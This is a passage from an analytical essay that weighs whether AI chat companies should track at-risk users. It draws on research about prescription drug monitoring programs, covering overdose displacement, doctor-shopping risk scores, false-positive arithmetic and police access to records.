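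This finding gives only limited support for having chat companies send alerts, because the same programs also gave police wider access to the records, and the study can't show whether the alerts made the difference. The small drop in heroin deaths may also have come with more deaths from more dangerous drugs. *Measuring relationships between proactive reporting state-level prescription drug monitoring programs* (Cerda, Ponicki and colleagues, 2020) linked programs of this type to fewer deaths from prescription-type opioids but 22% more from synthetic opioids, a group that includes fentanyl, in the same years.

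### Why the studies disagree

Studies count very different things as a "program." Li, Brady and colleagues (2014), in *Prescription drug monitoring and drug overdose mortality*, studied 1999 to 2008 and counted a program as running once a state began to collect prescriptions electronically. Few doctors were looking at the records then, and some states' laws explicitly exempted them from having to. Balestra and colleagues counted a program only once users could search it online themselves.

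Li and colleagues found 11% more overdose deaths in places with a program. Results for individual states ranged from 35% fewer deaths in Michigan to more than three times as many in Nevada. Nevada's program is unlikely to have tripled overdose deaths, because hardly anyone consulted its database. Differences between states that the researchers couldn't fully adjust for are a better explanation, and may also explain part of the 11%.

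The effect may also depend on the patients. Buchmueller and Carey found that databases had no measurable effect in Medicare unless doctors had to use them. Balestra and colleagues, who studied voluntary and mandatory programs together, found a substantial drop in prescribing, and they think the results differ mostly because their patients were younger and privately insured. Age may also affect who switches to other drugs. The Recovery Research Institute's *Prescription drug monitoring programs reduce opioid prescriptions and overdose* summarizes a study that linked mandates to fewer prescriptions and fewer overdoses among adolescents and young adults. Fewer people of that age will have had time to become dependent, so more of them may never start taking opioids.

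The largest difference between the studies is probably the illegal drug supply. In the early 2000s, a patient who lost a prescription might have bought someone else's pills. Ten years later he was more likely to buy heroin, and later still fentanyl, which is about 100 times as potent as morphine. Refusing a patient a prescription therefore became more dangerous.

*Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* (Joshi, Jent and colleagues, 2025) covers the years when this change happened. Between 2013 and 2020, the number of states with a mandate grew from two to 36. The paper links mandates to 11% more overdose deaths of all kinds and 15% more opioid deaths. Opioid deaths rose 14% among white people, 23% among Black people and 32% among Hispanic people. Deaths from prescription-type opioids, which mandates are supposed to reduce, did not clearly change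 overall but rose among Black and Hispanic people.

These are the most worrying results for supporters of monitoring, but they may exaggerate the harm. The researchers adjusted for other laws, local demographics and each county's existing trend, but not for how much fentanyl had reached the area. If states passed mandates as fentanyl was arriving, the mandates would look deadlier than they were. The same analysis links laws that widen access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, to 5% more overdose deaths. It seems more likely that states passed these laws where deaths were already climbing than that the laws caused the deaths, and the same could be true of mandates.

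Prescription records have also become less useful for predicting who will soon die of drug poisoning. *Drugs involved in Kentucky drug poisoning deaths* matched death certificates with the state's prescription database for 2,248 people who died in 2021. Fentanyl was involved in about 70% of the deaths. More than 80% of the people had received a prescription opioid at some point since 2008, but only about a quarter had filled a prescription for any controlled drug in the month before they died.

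Displacement would produce this pattern in a monitoring system's data, but so would a change in the drug market unrelated to monitoring. Across the studies, monitoring generally reduces prescribing and probably moves some dependent users to illegal drugs. It remains unclear whether monitoring has raised or lowered total deaths.

### Harm to other people

Counts of overdose deaths also miss effects on people who never took the drugs. Dave and colleagues used police reports from 31 states between 2006 and 2019 to study violence against women by current or former partners. They found no clear change in the first three years after a mandate, but over the next three, reported incidents fell by about 9%. Reported injuries fell by 9.5%, which suggests that violence fell, not just reporting.

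The researchers found some displacement here as well. Incidents in which police suspected the offender of using heroin roughly quadrupled, but from a very small number, and they stayed below 1% of the total. Incidents involving forced sex rose by 13%. That increase is serious, even though it hardly affects the average because these incidents made up only about 2% of the total. The researchers suspect that the switch to heroin contributed to the increase, but they had too few cases to investigate.

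If the fall in violence is real, monitoring may have helped partners even if it did not improve the average drug user's chance of surviving. The same could apply to chat tracking that aims to prevent violence. It would mostly protect people other than the users it tracks, so counting only what happens to users would miss the main benefit.

### When displacement cancels the gain

A few displaced people can undo a policy's benefits if they end up somewhere dangerous enough. Suppose 6,000 patients lose their prescriptions, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal overdose in a year. If nothing had changed, about six would have died that year.

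Now suppose that one in six, or 1,000 people, switch to heroin and face six times their former risk. Six of them will die. Even if the policy cuts the risk for the other 5,000 to zero, the total is still six deaths, so it has saved no lives on balance.

In general, the gain disappears when *pk* + (1 − *p*)*s* = 1, where *p* is the share of people who move, *k* is how many times more dangerous their new situation is, and *s* is the fraction of the old risk that remains for everyone else. In the example, *p* is one sixth, *k* is 6 and *s* is 0.

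| Share who move | Fall in risk for everyone else | How much worse the alternative must be to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 100% | 6 times |
| 1 in 6 | 50% | 3.5 times |
| 1 in 6 | 10% | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 10.9 times |

The less a policy helps the people who stay, the less displacement it takes to cancel the benefit. If one in six people move to an alternative and everyone else becomes only 10% safer, the gain disappears if the alternative is 1.5 times as dangerous as the original was before the policy. If only one in a hundred move, the alternative would have to be about eleven times as dangerous.

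The formula assumes that everyone starts with the same risk, which favors the policy. Those who switch are probably the most dependent, and so were already in the most danger. If the 1,000 who switch to heroin would have accounted for three of the six deaths anyway, their risk only has to double to cancel the whole gain.

The calculation understates the policy's benefits because it includes only people who already had prescriptions. It leaves out anyone who avoids addiction because a doctor never gave them a first prescription. That benefit could take years to appear in the death figures, whereas Balestra and colleagues found that deaths from heroin and fentanyl rose immediately.

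### Where chat users might go

A chat user who doesn't want a company to track him can go to another provider or run a downloadable model on his own computer. He can stay with the same company but use a new account or a temporary chat. Or he can keep quiet about whatever he thinks the company is looking for. These choices have quite different consequences.

Users who leave for another provider are not always worse off, because the new provider may be equally or more careful. A downloadable model is different because no company can see the conversation or step in if it becomes alarming. Some of these models may still refuse dangerous requests, but nobody can update the safeguards on a copy that someone already has.

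A user who opens a new account is often back where he would be without tracking. The assistant has the same training and gives the same answers, and lacks only his history. In the formula, *k* is then about 1, so the company loses the benefit of tracking him but does him no extra harm. However, the company may wrongly think it has dealt with him, as OpenAI may have thought when it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account. A temporary chat with ChatGPT should change even less, since OpenAI lets safety context carry over into it.

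The effect is hardest to judge when people keep using the assistant but stop telling it about their risk. The man who has had suicidal thoughts for fifteen years might still ask for recipes but no longer mention his bad nights. To the company, he would seem to be getting better. He may be better off if he talks to his sister instead, but if the assistant was the only one he told, he has lost that support and no other provider is replacing it.

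The conditions Kc and colleagues identified give a rough idea of how much displacement to expect. Alternatives to an assistant are much easier to find than heroin, so moving should be more common, though most users have less reason to move than a dependent patient does. A company can most easily influence the equivalent of treatment, which is the help its assistant offers. If a safety note leads to a better conversation and an offer of help that users want, they have less reason to leave.

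In the drug studies, people lost access to something they relied on. Banning or pausing someone's account resembles that much more than using a note to make one answer more careful. The drug evidence therefore gives more reason to avoid cutting people off than to avoid remembering what they said.

None of the drug studies can supply *p* or *k* for chat. A company could estimate part of *p* by giving a random half of its users safety notes, telling both halves which group they were in, and comparing how many in each stopped using the assistant. This would show how many left because of the notes, but not where they went. To find out where they went, researchers would need volunteers who agreed to share their use of every assistant over several months. People who agree to this probably mind being watched less than most, so the study would underestimate how many users leave. Researchers would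 also need to ask the volunteers about conversations they had decided not to have, since those leave no record.

### When the alternative is worse

Whether displacement does more harm than good in chat depends on the danger that the company is trying to prevent.

For suicide, the alternatives vary widely. A crisis counselor or a friend is probably better than any assistant, and a search engine may be about as good for a simple factual question. A companion app that agrees with everything could be much worse for someone who says that his family would be happier without him. So *k* could be below 1 for one person and very high for another. A company that wants to keep *k* low should make it easy for users to reach a human before they decide to leave.

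If a user planning violence switches to another assistant, the harm can grow even if that assistant is no worse, because the first company can no longer notice the danger or warn anyone. If the second company is just as watchful, it may catch the user after some delay, but it will start without the history of earlier conversations.

Displacement may do the least damage in cases of hacking and biological weapons. A patient who loses access to oxycodone may end up with fentanyl, which is stronger, whereas an attacker who loses access to a leading company's assistant may end up with a weaker one. If the weaker assistant can't help with the attack, displacement has reduced the danger, and *k* is below 1. This holds only while unmonitored models remain less capable, and only for tasks they can't already do.

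### Would sharing between companies help?

*Regulation attenuation* (Avilova, 2021) examines how a neighboring state without a database weakens a state's monitoring, since patients can get prescriptions there. Balestra and colleagues found signs of this. After a state's database opened, the number of patients with at least three in-state prescribers within three months fell by 16.5%. The number with several out-of-state prescribers also fell, but by less when more neighboring states had no database.

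Most states now exchange data, which should reduce the number of patients who cross a border for pills. It is much less clear whether this reduces deaths. According to NEJM Journal Watch, Fink and colleagues' review linked data sharing, among other program features, to fewer opioid overdoses. But Martins and colleagues found that, between 2010 and 2016, states with programs that were more likely to share data had 19% more heroin deaths than states with weak programs. Those programs also tended to cover more drugs and require faster reports from pharmacies, so data sharing may not be the cause.

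Kc and colleagues found a similar result. They rated mandates as stronger if, among other things, the state shared information with other states. Stronger mandates reduced prescriptions but increased heroin deaths. One way to reconcile these findings is that sharing prevents some overdoses on prescribed pills but causes others on heroin, because people who can no longer avoid monitoring by seeing a doctor in the next state buy from a dealer instead.

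A registry shared by the large AI companies could have the same effect. It would make switching between member companies less useful, but it couldn't cover models people run on their own computers. A small company that attracted users by promising not to track them would also have little reason to join. People who still wanted to leave would have fewer careful services to choose from.

For hacking and biology, driving users to assistants outside the registry may be acceptable or even desirable, because those assistants may be too weak to help with an attack. For suicide, it could be a serious mistake. If the man with suicidal thoughts leaves a careful assistant because it keeps notes on him, it is better for him to find another careful one that has no notes on him than to turn to an app that has no safeguards. Sharing the notes among all the careful companies could push him to that app.

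## Can a pattern of signals identify the right people?

A company might accept losing some users if its safety notes were mostly about people in danger, but the loss would be much harder to justify if most were about people with harmless reasons for asking, such as novelists and nurses. Researchers can use the drug databases to test how well a pattern of signals identifies people at risk, by comparing the patients it flags with those who later overdosed.

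### Turning a count into a threshold

There is no agreed threshold for doctor shopping, so each program sets its own. California's program sends an alert about anyone who uses six prescribers or six pharmacies in six months. The program in the Australian state of Victoria sends one after four prescribers in 90 days, according to *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation on Rates and Characteristics*. The man with back pain, who got oxycodone from five doctors in two weeks, would trigger an alert in Victoria but not in California.

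The thresholds that define doctor shopping rest partly on judgment. A widely used American measure requires four prescribers and four pharmacies within a year. Its designers drew on studies that linked such counts to overdose deaths, but they validated the final version by asking experts whether it looked reasonable, as *Assessment of Prescriber and Pharmacy Shopping Among the Family Members of Patients* explains. Studies have classed from 1% to 7.5% of opioid patients as doctor shoppers, depending on the definition and the patients, according to *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020*.

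In *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, McDonald and Carlson (2013) fitted a statistical model to 146 million prescriptions to sort patients into groups with different habits, rather than using a fixed threshold. The most extreme group, 0.7% of patients, averaged 32 prescriptions from ten prescribers in a year. They presumed that these patients were the doctor shoppers, but the model can't establish why the patients' prescriptions were unusual.

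### Five times the risk, but few of the overdoses

In *Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids*, Kaboré, Pagé and colleagues (2021) followed 3,437 people in Quebec for a year after they began long-term opioid treatment. They defined doctor shoppers as patients who had overlapping prescriptions from at least two prescribers and filled them at three or more pharmacies. After adjusting for illness and other medicines, they estimated that doctor shoppers were about five times as likely to overdose as the other patients.

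| | Overdosed | Did not overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor shopped | 4 | 239 |
| Did not doctor shop | 21 | 3,173 |

A doctor who took doctor shopping as a sign of a coming overdose would have been wrong about 239 of 243 people and would have missed 21 of the 25 overdoses. Even at five times the risk, few people with the warning sign overdosed, and most overdoses happened in the much larger group without it. The fivefold estimate is also very uncertain, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 19, and the raw counts give a ratio of only about 2.5.

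Depression was a better warning sign than doctor shopping in these data. Of the 25 people who overdosed, eight had a depression diagnosis from the previous year and four had doctor shopped. The comparison is rough because there were so few overdoses, but a prescription database contains no diagnoses, so a doctor who relied on it alone would not see the depression.

Addiction is more common than overdose, but Medicare's measures of risky opioid use identify it poorly. These measures include very high doses and doctor shopping, which means using several prescribers and pharmacies. *Using machine learning to predict risk of incident opioid use disorder* reports that they flagged 4,082 of 114,253 patients. Over twelve months, they caught 27% of the people with diagnosed opioid addiction, and 96% of the patients they flagged had no such diagnosis.

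Schneberk, Raffetto and colleagues (2020), in *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop*, used a sample of California's records to study patients whose number of prescribers crossed the state's threshold. They were 1.3% of about three million opioid patients, and 60% of them were women. Measured by strength, more than half of their opioids came from one main prescriber. No more than 5% came from emergency departments and similar clinics, contrary to the stereotype of a doctor shopper who goes from one emergency department to the next, although most of these patients had received an opioid from such a place at some point.

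The threshold also left out most of the patients on dangerous doses. A third of the doctor shoppers, or about 12,500 people, received the equivalent of more than 100 milligrams of morphine a day during their heaviest three months. The share was 18% among patients who had as many chances to doctor shop but used fewer prescribers. That group was eight times as large, however, so it included about 54,000 people on such doses.

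### The NarxCare score

Commercial software now combines these counts into scores. The best known is NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of 54 US monitoring programs have adopted it, though other papers give lower figures. Doctors may see its scores next to a patient's height, weight and allergies, according to Buonora et al. (2023).

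Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains how the software calculates Narx Scores. Each score summarizes a patient's use of one class of drug, such as narcotics (mainly opioids). The software totals the patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and days of overlapping prescriptions over four periods, the longest of which is two years. It ranks each total from 0 to 99 against other patients in the state, then takes a weighted average in which doses count for half. In the company's example, a patient with 15 prescribers and six pharmacies in two years has a weighted average of 63. The software appends the number of current prescriptions, which is two, as a last digit, so the score is 632.

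NarxCare also produces an Overdose Risk Score from nine inputs, all taken from the state database. The total opioid dose over the past year has the most weight, at 25% to 30%. The number of prescribers in the last 180 days, the classic sign of doctor shopping, has less than 1%. The manual describes the score as an indicator of the likelihood of an accidental overdose death. On its website, Bamboo Health denies that the score predicts whether someone will overdose, and says it shows similarities to patients who have died. These descriptions seem to conflict, because indicating the likelihood of a death means predicting it to some extent.

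Bamboo Health built this score from more than 5,000 overdose deaths in one Midwestern state and 500,000 patients who had not died of an overdose. The company reports that the score identified 57% of the people who died and wrongly marked 19% of the others. It also reports a precision of 75%, meaning three-quarters of the people the score marked had died.

The 75% figure can't apply to the patients a doctor sees, because the company's numbers are consistent only if about half of the people in the test had died. If one patient in a thousand is going to die, a score with the same error rates will be correct for roughly 0.3% of the people it flags.

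The score did much worse in a second state, where Bamboo Health tested it on about 400 deaths between 2017 and 2023. It marked 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who did not, which is barely better than chance. The company points out that illegal opioids, which the databases don't record, had become a much larger cause of death. It says a newer version of the score performs better.

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the score from the company's description and reached a precision of only 1% to 32%. They suggest that Bamboo Health may have used undisclosed data or steps, but the base rate could explain most of the gap. The researchers were predicting addiction treatment or opioid-related harm instead of death, and about 1% of patients had the outcome in one dataset and about 11% in the other. With the company's own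 error rates, precision would be about 3% in the first dataset and 27% in the second.

Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021) tested the narcotic score independently in *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program*. They asked customers picking up opioids at 19 pharmacies to complete a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use, then compared the answers with the scores. Given one risky customer and one low-risk customer, the risky one would have the higher score about 70% of the time. About a third of the customers with a raised score were low-risk according to the questionnaire.

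These false positives were more likely than other customers to be disabled, in poor health or in severe pain. Cochran and colleagues think the score is still useful for these customers, because it could lead a pharmacist to ask about poorly treated pain. That would be good, but the pharmacist might also assume that the customer is addicted.

### Who gets a high score by mistake

The pharmacy results support part of Oliva's criticism. She argues that the scores are probably too high for women and racial minorities with complex pain, people who are poor or live in rural areas, and people with disabilities or mental illness.

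This could happen to someone with a complex illness. A woman with cancer may receive large doses of opioids from an oncologist, a surgeon and a pain specialist. The Overdose Risk Score doesn't include her diagnosis, so her prescriptions count the same as anyone else's. It also counts buprenorphine towards a patient's total opioid dose, so starting addiction treatment may raise a patient's score.

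The evidence about women is weaker. Women made up 60% of California's doctor shoppers, only slightly more than their 57% share of other opioid patients. Bamboo Health's method is a better reason for concern. The company matched each person who died with patients of the same sex, which removes any overall difference between men's and women's death rates from the data. If men are more likely to die than women with the same prescriptions, a given score will exaggerate a woman's risk compared with a man's.

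McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found no public analysis of how well the Overdose Risk Score works for different groups and no study of whether using it helps patients. They contrast it with STORM, a score that the US Department of Veterans Affairs tested on more than 1.1 million of its patients and then evaluated in randomized studies. The department found that STORM predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white, and is trying to correct this.

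### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Chat companies have a harder task than the programs that run drug databases, because the people they most want to find are far rarer. As an invented example, suppose an assistant has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are dangerous, and a flag catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly marks only 0.1% of the rest.

| Rule | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flagged users who are dangerous |
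|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Two flags, with independent errors | 810 | About 100 | 89% |
| Two flags, with half of the errors repeated | 810 | About 50,000 | 1.6% |

More than 99% of users flagged once are harmless, even though the flag wrongly marks only 0.1% of harmless users. This happens because harmful users are so rare, here one in 100,000.

Supporters of tracking can point to the second row. If a company waits for a second flag, and that flag is unrelated to the cause of the first mistake, it will wrongly flag only 0.1% of the 100,000 people again. The company no longer identifies 90 of the dangerous users, but it removes nearly all the false positives.

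In the third row, half of the wrongly flagged people are flagged again for the same innocent reason, so the second flag adds very little. A dangerous user is then only 1.8 times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged again (90% compared with 50%), down from 900 times when errors are independent (90% compared with 0.1%). For at least half of the twice-flagged users to be dangerous, no more than about 0.8% of the mistakes could repeat.

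Combining signals therefore helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. A misread joke probably won't recur. But the novelist will ask about poison again next week because she is still writing the same book, and the nurse will ask about lethal doses as long as she has the same job.

Drug monitoring has the same problem. Bamboo Health's manual includes the example of a man with back pain who has seen 17 prescribers in a year and has a narcotic score of 671. According to the manual, he may simply attend a clinic where different doctors are on duty each time, which would be a single innocent explanation for all 17 prescribers.

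In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Algorithms for Predicting Opioid Overdose Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Lo-Ciganic, Huang and colleagues (2019) started with 268 pieces of information about patients, their doctors and where they lived. The best algorithm was good at ranking patients by risk. But when the researchers set it to catch 90% of the overdoses in the next three months, only one in 525 flagged patients overdosed.

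Requiring a second algorithm to agree would probably have helped less than one might hope. Among patients who did not overdose, the scores from the two best algorithms had a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be a perfect correlation), so a patient with a high score from one tended to get a high score from the other. Similarly, two chat classifiers could easily both flag the same unfinished novel as a sign of risk.

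A company could reduce this problem by counting different reasons instead of flags, so that ten questions about poison count once. It would then miss some dangerous people, since someone planning a poisoning may also ask only about poison. The company could also use human reviewers, who can recognize a novel when they read the novelist's chats. At ten minutes per account, reading all the accounts with one flag would take eight or nine full-time employees a year, which a large company can afford. But the reviewers would read the same words as the classifier, so they might make some of the same mistakes. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the reviewers disagreed about what the words meant.

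### Why heavy users get more flags

The calculation above gives each user one chance of a false flag, but every conversation is another chance. If one harmless conversation in 1,000 gets a false flag, a user's chance of at least one after *n* conversations is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Conversations | At least one false flag | At least two false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

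Someone who starts ten conversations a day reaches 1,000 in a little over three months. By then they are more likely than not to have a false flag, even though they are no more dangerous than anyone else. Waiting for a second flag widens the gap between users, because the heavy user is about six times as likely as the lighter user to have one false flag but more than fifty times as likely to have two.

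These figures assume that false flags occur at random. If they mostly fall on people like the novelist, fewer users will be falsely flagged, but those users will be flagged repeatedly.

A company could correct for heavy use by dividing a user's flags by their number of conversations. That would be fairer to heavy users, but someone who made one serious threat in 1,000 conversations would have a very low flag rate. The company could instead exempt the most explicit threats and apply the correction only to weak signals, which are the ones that need adding up.

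### A score that fades with time

A company could also give older flags less weight. For example, each flag could start at one point and lose half its value every 30 days. A user's score would then be the sum of 2^(−*a*/30) over all their flags, where *a* is a flag's age in days. If the company looks more closely at anyone whose score reaches 1.5, a user needs at least two flags to qualify, and a user with only two qualifies only if they came within 30 days of each other.

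| Flags | Score |
|---|---|
| One, 90 days ago | 0.13 |
| Two, 90 days apart, the second today | 1.13 |
| Two, a week apart, the second today | 1.85 |
| One every 30 days for a year, the latest today | Almost 2 |

NarxCare's scores already give older prescriptions less weight in a similar way. Its four time periods overlap, so a prescription from last month counts in all of them, while one from 18 months ago counts only in the longest.

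Fading solves the problem of isolated mistakes. If the system misreads a user's joke in March, the flag adds almost nothing to their score by summer, and the user doesn't have to know about it or appeal. Fading also prevents a long-standing customer from collecting enough stray flags over several years to look dangerous.

It does much less for people who keep getting flagged. If the man with recurring suicidal thoughts has a bad night every 30 days, his score halves between them, but it still reaches 1.5 on the second bad night and exceeds 1.5 on every one after that. Heavy users also remain at a disadvantage. At the earlier error rate, someone who has ten conversations a day and gets a false flag has a 26% chance of another within 30 days, compared with 3% for someone who has one conversation a day.

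A fading score can also miss real danger. If someone prepares an attack slowly, with 90 days between worrying conversations, their score never rises much above 1.1. A shorter half-life clears harmless people sooner but misses more of these slow cases, so a company has to choose between the two errors. It might reasonably choose a short half-life for a suicidal crisis and a longer one for signs of a planned attack.

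A falling score may not mean that the person is safer, either. The user may have recovered, moved to another assistant or stopped mentioning the subject. NarxCare's help page similarly warns that the lowest score, 000, can mean that data are missing rather than that the patient has taken no drugs. It also warns that quite different histories can produce the same score. A chat score of 1.85 could come from two threats or from two chapters of a novel, so anyone who acts on the score needs to see what produced it.

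### What is known about accuracy in chat

The best publicly available numbers are on suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 100 million users, that would be 150,000 people. A flag with the invented error rates used above would catch 135,000 of them and wrongly mark about 100,000 others, so more than half of the people it flagged would be correctly flagged.

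The base rate is therefore a much smaller obstacle to finding suicidal conversations than to finding the rare person who will attack someone. But recognizing suicidal thoughts in a conversation is easier than predicting a suicide attempt. A flag on the man who has had suicidal thoughts for fifteen years would accurately reflect what he said, but it would be a poor guide to whether he will attempt suicide.

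The 0.15% is uncertain for the same reason. If a system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors alone would produce two-thirds of that figure. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably. It also accepts that a system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it doesn't say how many of its flags are wrong or how many cases its system misses.

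OpenAI's later publications don't fill this gap. When OpenAI introduced safety summaries, it scored their factuality but gave no false-positive rate. It also announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals in one quarter but, as Bot Mutiny noted, gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the people referred posed a real threat.

Even expert judgment is an imperfect standard for checking flags. When OpenAI asked clinicians to grade ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health and suicide, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A user's state of mind is probably harder to judge than a reply that everyone can read.

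Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that monitoring for misuse across a user's conversations shows promise where checks on single messages fall short. But results from such tests don't translate easily into real use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is rare in the world but not in a test designed to study it. They compare monitors at a setting that allows false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations. That setting is reasonable for comparing monitors, but at that rate a company with 100 million harmless conversations a day could face 10 million false alarms.

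A company could measure its false positives fairly easily by having trained staff review a random sample of flagged accounts, and it could publish the results. Missed cases are much harder to count. In the invented example, one flag misses 100 dangerous people among nearly 100 million unflagged users. Reviewers would have to read about a million private accounts to find one of them, which would be impractical and a serious intrusion. A company is more likely to learn about a missed case after an attack, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account.

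## Who can see the record, and what that does to users

The harm from a mistaken record depends on who can see it. If a false flag only makes an assistant more careful, a nurse gets one guarded answer, but if a detective or a lawyer can read it, she could lose her job. Access also affects how useful the record is, because people who expect strangers to read what they say may say less.

### New York's locked room

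In 1972 New York passed a law requiring doctors to write prescriptions for the most dangerous legal drugs in triplicate, with one copy going to the state health department. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whalen v. Roe* (1977) describes the department's precautions. Staff copied about 100,000 forms a month onto magnetic tape, kept the tapes in a locked cabinet, and ran the computer with no outside connection. They stored the forms in a room protected by a locked wire fence and an alarm, and destroyed them after five years. Seventeen employees had access to the files, and another 24 investigators could look into suspicious cases. In 20 months the state used the computerized data in only two investigations of suspected overuse by patients.

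A group of patients and doctors sued anyway. One child had stopped taking his medication over fears that the file would mark him as an addict. One patient had started getting his drugs in another state, and one doctor refused to prescribe such drugs.

The Court upheld the law unanimously. It reasoned that the state could reasonably expect the file to deter misuse and help investigators, and it saw no evidence that officials would break the confidentiality rules. The justices accepted that fear of the file had put some people off the drugs, but noted that pharmacies still filled about 100,000 prescriptions a month. That figure shows that many patients kept getting the drugs, but not how many stayed away. A chat company would have the same problem, because it can't count the messages that people decided not to send.

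The Court did not say how it would rule if private data got out, or if a state built a system without comparable safeguards. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, warned that central storage and easy access "vastly increase the potential for abuse."

### How access widened

Modern programs give many more people access. Oliva (2024) reports in *Expecting Medication Surveillance* that every state now lets police see its database under some conditions. Between 2012 and 2023, the number of programs that send unsolicited reports rose from 12 to 26 for law enforcement and from 13 to 35 for licensing boards. An officer who receives such a report doesn't need to suspect anyone beforehand, because the software has already flagged someone.

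The databases also reveal more than they used to. A prescription often shows what the diagnosis is, and most programs now cover drugs for anxiety, addiction, seizures and gender dysphoria as well as pain. Some states have added information from criminal courts and child welfare cases. Oliva fears that states that ban abortion could start monitoring abortion pills, since many states can add a drug through a simple rule change. Oliva does not report that any state has done this.

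A case in Utah shows how police can use a database when they have no suspect. In 2013 a detective investigating morphine missing from ambulances searched the prescription records of all 480 employees of the local fire service without a warrant. Prosecutors charged two of them over their own prescriptions, which had nothing to do with the missing morphine, and later dropped both cases. Utah then changed its law to require a warrant.

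### Which states require a warrant

A study in the medical journal *JAMA* examined what each state requires before police can see testosterone prescriptions in its database. According to results posted by Vergel, the founder of an online men's health forum, 11 states required a warrant, 14 required a subpoena, and 24 required neither. To get a warrant, police must persuade a judge that they have probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena is easier to get, and some agencies can issue one themselves.

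Queer Science Lab's *The Cops May Know About Your Testosterone* lists Florida, Oklahoma and Tennessee among the 24 and says these states share records on demand. That probably goes too far, because a state can impose other conditions. *PDMP Policies and Capabilities*, a 2022 survey by PDMP TTAC, the center that advises the programs, found that 28 of them required a warrant, court order or subpoena. The other 26 required an active investigation, a proper need or probable cause. These conditions still offer less protection if nobody outside the police checks that an officer has met them.

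Oregon and New Hampshire are among the states with the strictest limits on police access. According to the Oregon PDMP's *Law Enforcement Information Request Procedure*, police there need a search warrant or a court order based on probable cause, not just a subpoena. Both states have defended such rules in court against the DEA, the federal drug agency, and lost.

### Oregon and New Hampshire against the DEA

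In September 2012 the DEA sent Oregon's program two subpoenas, without a judge's approval, for the records of one patient and two doctors. Oregon asked a federal court to rule that the agency needed a court order. Four patients and a doctor joined the case with help from the American Civil Liberties Union. They argued that the agency needed a warrant based on probable cause, a stricter requirement than the one Oregon sought. One patient was a retired chief executive with agonizing kidney stones. Two others, a lawyer and a medical student, took testosterone for gender identity disorder, so anyone who saw their prescriptions could guess their diagnosis.

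In *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, Haggerty (2014) ruled for the patients, finding that the subpoenas violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. He relied partly on the tradition of medical confidentiality, which goes back to the Hippocratic Oath.

An appeals court reversed this in *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration* (McKeown, 2017), without deciding whether the searches were constitutional. The court held that the patients and the doctor had no right to bring their claim because the DEA had not asked for their records. Their fear that it might, and the doctor's greater reluctance to prescribe, were not enough under Supreme Court precedent. The court also held that federal law overrode Oregon's requirement for a court order.

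Haggerty had pointed out that the DEA does not tell people when it investigates them. Patients may therefore not know to sue if the agency has taken their records, and they can't sue merely because they fear that happening.

The New Hampshire case did reach the constitutional question. In June 2018 the DEA demanded more than two years of one person's prescription records from Michelle Ricco Jonas, who managed the state's program. She refused because state law required a court order based on probable cause. Howard (2022), in *United States Department of Justice v. Michelle Ricco Jonas*, ruled for the DEA on two grounds.

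One of the court's reasons was that the government regulates controlled drugs so closely that patients can't reasonably expect to keep these prescriptions from it. Pharmacies already had to keep almost the same information and let officers inspect it without a warrant. The court said the database "merely aggregates" those records.

The other was the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court developed it in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialed phone numbers. Ricco Jonas argued that patients have little choice, because they can avoid the database only by going without treatment or filling their prescriptions in another state. Howard answered that prescriptions reveal limited information, "at most" a diagnosis or several possible ones.

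The first ground is hard to reconcile with the reason states built these databases, which is that a combined record shows what separate prescriptions don't. The combined record also saves an officer from guessing which pharmacies a patient used.

Courts have so far rejected such arguments. According to the law firm Phelps Dunbar, every court to consider the matter has ruled that the DEA's authority overrides state limits on access. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that California's supreme court also let the state medical board search the database without a warrant, because it found that public safety outweighed the intrusion on privacy. A state law requiring a warrant therefore protects patients only from searches by the state's own police.

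### What police can demand from a chat company

Chats have stronger protection than prescriptions, at least from police. The main US law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and remote storage in mind. Investigators can get basic account details with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the content of messages. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment protects emails even though a provider stores them. It is less certain whether the 1986 law covers conversations with AI assistants.

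OpenAI sorts requests along the same lines. In its policy for governments, it commits to releasing data only under valid legal process or in an emergency that could kill or seriously injure someone (OpenAI, 2025).

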